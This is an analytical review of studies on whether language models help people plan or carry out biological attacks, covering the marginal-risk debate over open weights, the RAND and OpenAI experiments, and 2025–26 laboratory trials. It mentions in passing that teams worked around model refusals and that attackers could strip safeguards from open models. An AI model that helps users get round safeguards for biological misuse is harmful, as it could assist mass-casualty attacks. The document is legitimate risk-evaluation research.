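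Comparing a new model with older open models is the most convenient option for developers and has drawn the most suspicion. The comparison can correctly show little added risk for each release while the total risk climbs, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a "slippery slope". Williams and colleagues add that two models with slightly different strengths may do more damage together than either could alone, so a new model that is no better than existing ones can still add risk.

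*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, raises a moral objection as well. It imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance every month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. That seems right as a judgement of the laboratory. But a regulator who can stop only one of the two still needs to know how much safer that would make the world, which is what the marginal figure measures.

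By 2026, none of this had settled how the risks of open and closed models compare. In their paper on managing the risks of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much more risk open weights would pose than closed ones. Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

### Who has to prove what

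The recommendations at the end of the paper, rather than the framework itself, cover what governments should do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund independent research and to consider further intervention if the marginal risks turn out to be serious once the uncertainty has fallen. They also say that policymakers should not impose heavy compliance costs on open developers without sufficient justification, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions.

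Others have made the researchers' question about marginal risk a condition for passing laws. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Casado as one of their opponents. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, seven of whom had worked on the framework. The article said that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

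Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that a high standard of evidence treats risks unevenly because the available evidence is a biased sample of them. Companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, and harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory get less attention. An unprecedented disaster also leaves no record until it happens. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

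They also complain that five of the 17 authors had company ties which the article did not disclose. One was Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research. She had also worked on the framework paper, which did list her as a Meta employee. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not affect whether the 17 were right about evidence.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They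 list 15 examples of process rules, including government registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would let weak evidence count against a ban on releasing weights, because a ban is a substantive rule. They still disagree about rules like compulsory risk assessment, which Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt without waiting. The 17 researchers had also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, but had not said how regulators should bring them about.

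The distinction is less clear for open weights than for food. One of the 15 rules would require developers to monitor how people use their models and report on it regularly. For the developer of a closed model, this is an administrative task. The developer of an open model usually can't see how people use it, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that it may be unable to meet duties concerning downstream use. If so, a strict monitoring rule would prevent open release even without mentioning it. Compulsory testing before release does not have this problem.

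The case for asking for evidence before a release is stronger because a developer cannot take back published weights, whereas a government can reverse a decision to delay a model by three months. Let *p* be the probability that the model would add serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *q* the probability that a three-month study would reveal it in time to stop the release, and *B* the value that users lose by waiting. The delay is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *B*. This can hold without proof that the model is dangerous, and if the harm is a pandemic, *p* can be quite small.

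Supporters of open release can use the same formula to reply. *B* is not zero, and the people who bear it include researchers and small companies who had no say in the decision. *H* includes only harm that would not have happened anyway, so it is smaller if an equally capable open model is already available. *q* is low if the study is badly designed, so delaying release for another exercise without a control group would achieve very little.

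The other main objection is that a careful comparison takes months, and developers release better models before it is finished. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how the risk changes. If a model remains easy to jailbreak, better reasoning makes misuse more practical. A reassuring result for Llama 2 would therefore have been poor evidence about R1.

The framework had already partly addressed this. The accompanying blog post says that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later. In the framework's sixth step, analysts state their assumptions about future capabilities, but it gives no guidance on how to forecast those capabilities well. Its acknowledged limitations are that it cannot deal with risks nobody has thought of, and that it is not a complete method for deciding on a release because it does not weigh the benefits against the risks.

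Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the framework, doubt that anyone can make good predictions about the most extreme risks. According to Casper and colleagues, they argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data to calibrate such predictions, and that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. That is a stronger claim than anything in the framework, and it is hard to accept for open weights. Casper and colleagues write in their paper on open-weight models that research has consistently put open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer can therefore remove the refusals from its newest closed model and test it on beginners, with a control group, to learn roughly what an open model will offer them a year later. Outsiders cannot run that test without the developer's help, and the warning time may be shrinking, since Zhang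 reports that the gap has narrowed considerably.

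## Did the first controlled experiments settle the question?

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, the research organisation whose results the hackathon's co-author had been waiting for, each published the comparison that the class exercise and the hackathon had lacked. Both studies gave some people a language model as well as the internet and others the internet alone. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

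### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) had 45 researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. RAND employed 27 of them, and the other 18 came from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They worked in teams of three on four scenarios, with attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model, so the main comparison was between eight teams with a model and four without. Assignment was random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

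Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied each plan's biology score by its security score and took the square root, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, but a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

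The two models, which RAND did not name, hampered their users in different ways. One refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its teams had to spend time checking its answers. One team using this second model said it had given them the information they needed, but that team then received the lowest score of the 12. People can find a chatbot helpful without doing better work, which is a reason to be wary of the hackathon's finding that almost everyone thought the unrestricted model was more helpful.

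RAND added two teams with little experience of biology or language models, and both scored very poorly despite having a model. No equally inexperienced team worked with only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the model helped them. A third added team, skilled at getting past refusals, scored highest of all the teams, but the researchers credited its reading of scientific papers rather than the model.

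Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. This is a serious problem for a comparison with only four control teams, because one unusual team can noticeably shift the average. One of the four spent the first page of its plan arguing with the premise of its scenario, and the researchers suspected that it had underperformed.

### A hundred people and GPT-4

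OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people working alone. Fifty had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and the other 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Each person had up to five hours to answer five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

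Specialists from Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores differed by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students, also in favor of those with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant.

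The study also recorded time taken and perceived difficulty, which are relevant to Gopal and colleagues' claim about time and effort. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, and no significant difference in how difficult people found the questions. But the research questions took only about 20 to 30 minutes each, so the result is weak evidence about a project lasting months.

The two studies are also not fully independent. Gryphon Scientific helped RAND design its exercise and supplied the 18 participants and two of the eight scorers. If the consultancy overlooked something about biological attacks, that could have affected both sets of results.

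### The argument over the correction

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It corrected for multiple comparisons because it had also tested many other things.

At the usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05, researchers have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time they test something that has no effect. If they run 50 independent tests on a chatbot that provides no help, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.001 to count as significant, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5 percent.

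OpenAI tested every measure, for every task, in both groups. It did not state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests. The table shows how the number of tests affects a comparison of 25 people with 25 others. It assumes, for illustration, that scores within each set of 25 have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 1.5 points, and that the researchers test only for an improvement, as OpenAI did.

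| Tests corrected for | Threshold for each p-value | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experts' overall accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.71 points |
| 2 (overall accuracy of experts and students) | 0.025 | 0.85 points |
| 10 (accuracy on each task, both groups) | 0.005 | 1.14 points |
| 50 (every measure on each task, both groups) | 0.001 | 1.39 points |

On these assumptions, a gain of 0.88 points would be significant in the top two rows but not in the bottom two, even though the experts' answers are the same in all four. The correction also makes a real effect easier to miss. If GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores by 0.88 points, a study of this size would detect it about 65 percent of the time with a single test, but only about 13 percent of the time with a correction for 50 tests.

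Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, objected in his newsletter to the Bonferroni correction. He argued that it is meant for cases where a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. He said OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, which was that people would answer more accurately with GPT-4. By correcting for all the other comparisons, he argued, OpenAI had underreported a result it should have treated as significant. He thought this was probably a mistake rather than deliberate.

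Marcus has the stronger argument. If the main question is whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, also testing how innovative their answers were or how hard they found the questions should not make a gain in accuracy harder to establish. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when measures overlap, and accurate answers are often complete too. But OpenAI listed accuracy as one of five measures without naming it as the main one, so a critic who singles out the experts' accuracy after seeing the results is cherry-picking to some degree. Marcus proposes a larger study of experts with one test chosen in advance, which would avoid both problems.

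Some of his other figures are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that the chance of five coin tosses all coming up tails is 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually able people, they could have raised its results on all five, so the tasks are not independent like coin tosses.

Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he described the GPT-4 group as four times more likely to succeed. If those five high scores had been distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would have landed in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus had also chosen the most striking result from five tasks. He was right that it deserved a follow-up, but it shows very little on its own.

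Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presented the dispute more neutrally. He wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, which is slightly too broad because OpenAI's footnote concerned only total accuracy. He focused less on which side was right than on how much policymakers could learn from either study, and he warned against treating the findings as conclusive.

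OpenAI seems to have had doubts about its own method. In the same document, it argued that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but that overlooking a dangerous model could do much more harm than a false alarm. That is a good reason not to rely on a Bonferroni correction when looking for danger. Given that argument, it is odd that OpenAI opened its account by saying that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". With the spread assumed in the table, the experts' results would be compatible with a true gain anywhere from almost zero to about 1.7 points.

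### What such small samples can rule out

Mouton and colleagues published enough figures from RAND's exercise to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The interval runs from about 1.25 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better.

The upper end of that range would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3 on the nine-point scale, and the scorers would still have described such a plan as having multiple flaws. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that the models of summer 2023, with their refusals in place, did not turn poor plans into good ones. But a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed among 12 teams, so the exercise is not evidence that the models made no difference.

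Mouton and colleagues discussed this problem. They estimated that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times larger. That estimate is optimistic, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many teams could have detected a difference of about 0.3 points at best. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

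The summaries of these experiments were less careful. One of the RAND report's key findings was that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could assist with. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2023), a newsletter item about a preliminary version of the study, had warned that attacks which once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. But the following January, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2024) said the results suggested that current models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. Walsh thought this kind of conclusion might be overstated, since the exercise had tested only planning. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), a Semafor news report, described OpenAI's result as good news, "sort of".

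Some academic critics of the misuse studies made the same mistake. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research and complained, with good reason, that it was immature and often opaque about its methods. But they still concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They based this partly on the two null results, which can't rule out a danger if the experiments were too weak to detect one. They also cited an American government commission on biotechnology that had reached a similar view.

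Peppin and colleagues also gave RAND's sample size as 45 and described OpenAI's as more than twice as large. This makes RAND's exercise look bigger than it was, because the 45 people produced 15 plans and the main analysis compared 12 of them.

These studies give supporters of restrictions little evidence either. In RAND's exercise, the teams with a model did slightly worse on average. The gain OpenAI found for experts may well be real, but nobody knows how 0.88 points on a written test would affect the chance of an attack. OpenAI said it did not know what level of improvement would be dangerous.

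Marcus answered that even a tiny effect could matter, because a single success might be as deadly as Covid-19. That is a sensible reason to want better studies and perhaps to be cautious in the meantime, but it does not make the existing results more precise. The studies were also much too small to detect a tiny effect. With the spread assumed in the table, a trial would need about 445 students in each group, compared with OpenAI's 25, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.25 points with a single test.

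Larger samples are expensive, and in this field they also teach more people about creating biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI limited its number of participants. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run controlled studies of language models in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The median study had 110 participants, about the same as OpenAI's.

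### Written plans and guarded models

Both studies measured only what people could write down, a limit that more participants would not have removed. Nobody had to grow, build or release anything. RAND's researchers expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found dangerous information online. Because bioterrorism is rare, it inferred that the main obstacles were probably other things, such as a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise. These views support 1a3orn's point about blockers, although neither study tested it. Researchers took up the question in a laboratory trial published in 2026.

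Scores on written answers can overstate or understate what people learned. Language models produce long, detailed text, and OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from people recording more detail rather than knowing more. But Walsh noted that a participant in OpenAI's study who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who knew nearly everything could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing, so the accuracy scores could have hidden some of what people learned from GPT-4.

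For the debate about open weights, the choice of models was at least as big a limitation. RAND did not test any fine-tuned models or models stripped of their safeguards, and its teams complained repeatedly about refusals. An attacker with an open model could remove those refusals first. Marcus also raised this point and said nobody knew whether open models without safeguards would be more useful to attackers than closed ones.

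OpenAI came closer to testing it by giving the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. This is similar to what an attacker would have after removing the refusals from an equally capable open model. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get round its safeguards.

The results don't establish whether safeguards explain why the experts gained 0.88 points and the students only 0.25. The experts used a version of GPT-4 without the safeguards, but they also knew more biology, asked more detailed questions and may have been better at spotting mistakes. If the safeguards did explain the difference, the study would support restricting open weights, since refusals would have prevented most of the gain. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the safeguards by randomly giving half of the experts with GPT-4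 the ordinary version, though it would have needed more experts to get a clear answer.

Even the research version of GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, without the extra virology training that Gopal and colleagues had given Llama 2. For security reasons, participants also could not use GPT-4's tools for web browsing and data analysis. Neither study therefore tested an open model specialised for the task. Such a model might have done better than GPT-4, or it might have been less capable overall, as RAND's researchers thought possible.

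The results also aged quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that general-purpose models had advanced substantially on tests of biological weapons expertise since May 2024, which made large-scale risks from near-future models harder to rule out. People may also get better at using the same model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI now, whereas the safety question is how well they would use it a few years after its release.

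By the end of 2025, two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey, were arguing that the risk had already arrived. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) reported that three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, all gave accurate guidance on a sensitive procedure in virology. The 2024 exercise, which this seems to contradict, measured something different. Mouton and colleagues had tested whether having a model improved a team's plan, whereas Brent and McKelvey showed what newer models could tell a knowledgeable questioner. The newer models might have improved those plans too, but Brent and McKelvey's dialogues with them had no control group and so could not show it.

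## What have laboratory trials and larger studies found since 2025?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, physically carrying out the kinds of tasks that earlier experiments had only asked people to describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked for the research organisation Active Site, published the results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. METR (2026), an AI testing organisation whose researcher helped to run the trial, explained the motive in a post. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability in a laboratory.

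### Eight weeks at the bench

The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps scientists take to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first had to show they could measure liquids accurately. The next three tasks, the core ones, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

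The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous conversations. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

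Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without access (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), so the trial provided no evidence that the models helped people finish.

The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks because they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets.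 Marcus and OpenAI also differed on whether to correct, and here too the uncorrected result seems worth taking seriously, though not as an established finding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include all three developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code, and say the funders had no authority over the design.

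### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The trial was large for its field, but its statistical power depended on how many participants completed the core tasks. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would do so. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

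Both groups did far worse than this. Outside specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, they had forecast success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. When successes are this rare, one or two people can change the result, so a trial of 153 people provides much less information than its size suggests.

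Hong and colleagues recalculated the statistical power using the success rate they had observed in the internet group. They expressed possible effects as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio of 2 means that using models doubles those odds. The table converts their figures into success rates.

| Scenario | Success with internet only | Success with models | Chance of a significant result |
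|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the design | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Models double the odds, at the observed rate | 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |
| Models triple the odds, at the observed rate | 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |

If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect it almost two times in three. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 315 people per group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

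Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. According to the model, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and the probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent.

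The pooled ratio is above 1, even though the model group did slightly worse in the main result, because it also uses successes at single tasks. The main result counts only people who completed all three core tasks. The model group had a higher success rate at four of the five tasks, all except cloning. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. If AI helps a lot with growing cells and not at all with cloning, an average is not much use for judging how much it helps someone who needs to do both.

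The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. It is still useful for ruling out very large effects. Active Site passed the results to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a scenario in which a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can check this collective judgement, but a fivefold effect on the average task is well outside the range that Hong and colleagues found for mid-2025 models.

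### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. A further analysis estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that models helped people progress, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend.

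The 21-out-of-22 result is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent, like the tasks in Marcus's coin-tossing argument. If slightly more of the model group started a task, that lead could carry through every later step. The separate analyses of progress use only the furthest step each person reached, which avoids this problem. Their results are in the same direction but less certain.

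The trial ended too soon to show whether partial progress matters. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 16, in which case the trial understated the danger. Or he might reach the same obstacle a little earlier and stay there.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models rated them as less and less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging cell health by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

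The trial left out several things an attacker would have to do. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials or set anything up, and practised the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that anyone could complete such a project alone. They also say that their figures may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since an attacker could use newer models or specialised biological tools.

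### A much larger gain on a computer

The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported an apparently opposite result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several leading models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets.

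The headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so people with models gave correct answers about 3.5 times as often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without explaining that the figure is an odds ratio. It is not directly comparable with the 1.42 in the laboratory trial, which is a ratio of success rates.

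AI's effect on novices' scores is still large. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices averaged 0.051 out of 1 without AI and 0.277 with it. Experts working without AI had averaged 0.222, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it, compared with 0.310 for experts.

However, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices using models scored 0.253. This makes it less surprising that novices with models outscored experts, since a novice could get a good score by copying the model's answers. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether novices understood an answer well enough to act on it, which matters in a policy debate about what novices can do.

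The evidence also comes from only 57 people. Ten people without a science background answered all six sets of written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had studied science and could program, did the two sets of longer computing tasks, usually one task each. The ten non-scientists alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern, so *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, is only partly right to call both this study and the laboratory trial randomised. Comparing people with themselves makes sense with a small group, but ten people are a narrow basis for claims about novices in general.

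Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. The abstract's wording, that they "reported little difficulty", is somewhat stronger, since people who don't mention refusals may still have met some. If the finding is roughly right, it weakens the case for treating open weights differently, for the same reason the MIT class exercise did.

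### Why the two results are compatible

Differences between the models cannot explain much of the contrast, because both studies gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. With a baseline of 5 percent accuracy, even the lowest odds ratio in Zhang and colleagues' interval would make correct answers about 2.4 times as common, near the top of the range Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks.

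A model may supply the whole answer to a written question, but in the laboratory a novice has to turn its advice into actions, notice when something has gone wrong, and keep doing both for weeks. If a model gives good advice 90 percent of the time, and a novice follows it correctly 80 percent of the time, the chance of getting one step right is 72 percent. For ten independent steps with no second attempts, it is less than 4 percent. The real trial allowed repeated attempts, but small errors can still stop a beginner at many points in a long procedure.

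In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that manual skill, or what specialists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice, is only part of the remaining barrier. In a joint project by SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial's cloning task. Before doing any cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

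In the model group, 60 people requested materials and 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 had used in their final attempts and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded. In the original analysis, it had looked as if most people failed because of their laboratory skills, since 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones.

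The success rate at the bench might therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 percent (12 of 56) that the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the people with faulty plans would have failed anyway. The 29 who planned correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41 percent is too high for novices as a group. But the reanalysis shows that models gave bad advice on a task that required no manual skill.

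This fits the one exception in Zhang and colleagues' results. Models helped novices on every set except a long virology design problem, which was similar to the planning behind the laboratory tasks. Novices scored 0.534 on it with models and 0.582 without them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because both groups received the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence by itself. Still, both studies suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices less with long design problems than with separate questions.

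Why novices failed matters for policy. If they mainly lacked manual skill, a more knowledgeable model might change little, as some critics of the early studies expected, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, a better model could remove it. The laboratory trial gives some support to both explanations. Zhang and colleagues say that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but this goes beyond their data because nobody in their study entered a laboratory. They acknowledge elsewhere that the effect on physical work is an open question.

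Their recommendation also reverses the burden of proof that Kapoor and colleagues favoured, by asking governments and developers either to show that available models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen safeguards before wide release. Open-weight developers would find it hard to strengthen safeguards. The study does not justify treating open models this way, because it compared people who had models with people who had none. Neither it nor the laboratory trial compared an open model with a closed one.

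The laboratory trial is still relevant to open models. If open models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, as Casper and colleagues reported, then those released in the first half of 2026 should have been about as capable as the models in the trial. The lack of safety classifiers in the trial makes the comparison closer. But the participants did not use a model fine-tuned for biology, which an attacker with open weights could try to make.

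### Five people per group at Los Alamos

An earlier, smaller laboratory study had some of the same problems. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory work. The participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

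On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it completed all three days. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would produce a lead at least this large about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the count was four with o1 and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it. As the researchers say, the results are consistent with a benefit, but they would also be unsurprising if o1 made no difference.

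Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike. The researchers also thought the task was too easy, because most people in the internet group eventually completed it. They recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. The larger trial shows the risk in that advice. Its core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone completed them even with AI, so the main comparison rested on very few completions. A useful task has to be difficult for the control group but possible for people with a model, and designers cannot know in advance whether a task meets both conditions.

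Romero-Severson and colleagues defend their descriptive approach by arguing that significance tests don't make sense when people differ so much in aptitude and motivation and success is so hard to measure. They would rather record details such as the number and type of mistakes at each stage.

In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The final version used text and seemed to avoid this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Based on these observations, the researchers suggest that AI companies could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, an idea that a simple count of successes and failures would not have produced. This may not work for open-weight models, since users could train the refusal away.

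They argue that detailed description is enough because regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that requires a single clear answer. But publishing a model's weights is such a decision, and whoever makes it needs at least a rough idea of the size of the effect, which a study of ten people cannot provide. Researchers can also combine detailed description with a large trial. Hong and colleagues randomised a large group and recorded each step, and other researchers later used the step-by-step data to find an explanation for many of the failures.

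### What makes these trials hard to run

Some difficulties would remain even with much larger samples. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 for their study of uplift research. The RAND-led team included Hong and a co-author of RAND's 2024 experiment, so it knew the problems first-hand. Only one person from an AI company agreed to take part, and three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be made public.

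Several of the researchers worried that people in the control group would secretly use AI. Their remedies included locked-down computers, blocked websites and a chance at the end for participants to admit to cheating without penalty. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Cheating therefore does not explain the null result, unless many others used AI and did not report it.

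Blocking all AI for the control group creates a different problem, because the trial then measures what AI as a whole adds to an older kind of internet search rather than what an open model adds to closed chatbots. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the control group has and choose them to fit the decision the trial is meant to inform.

Motivation is harder to reproduce because researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They use students or professionals, who have different reasons for taking part. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the people who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance, and so had little incentive to cheat. That arrangement also gave them little incentive to persist with a difficult question. A determined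 attacker might work much harder than any of these participants, but would also need to find a laboratory and hide the work, which no participant had to do.

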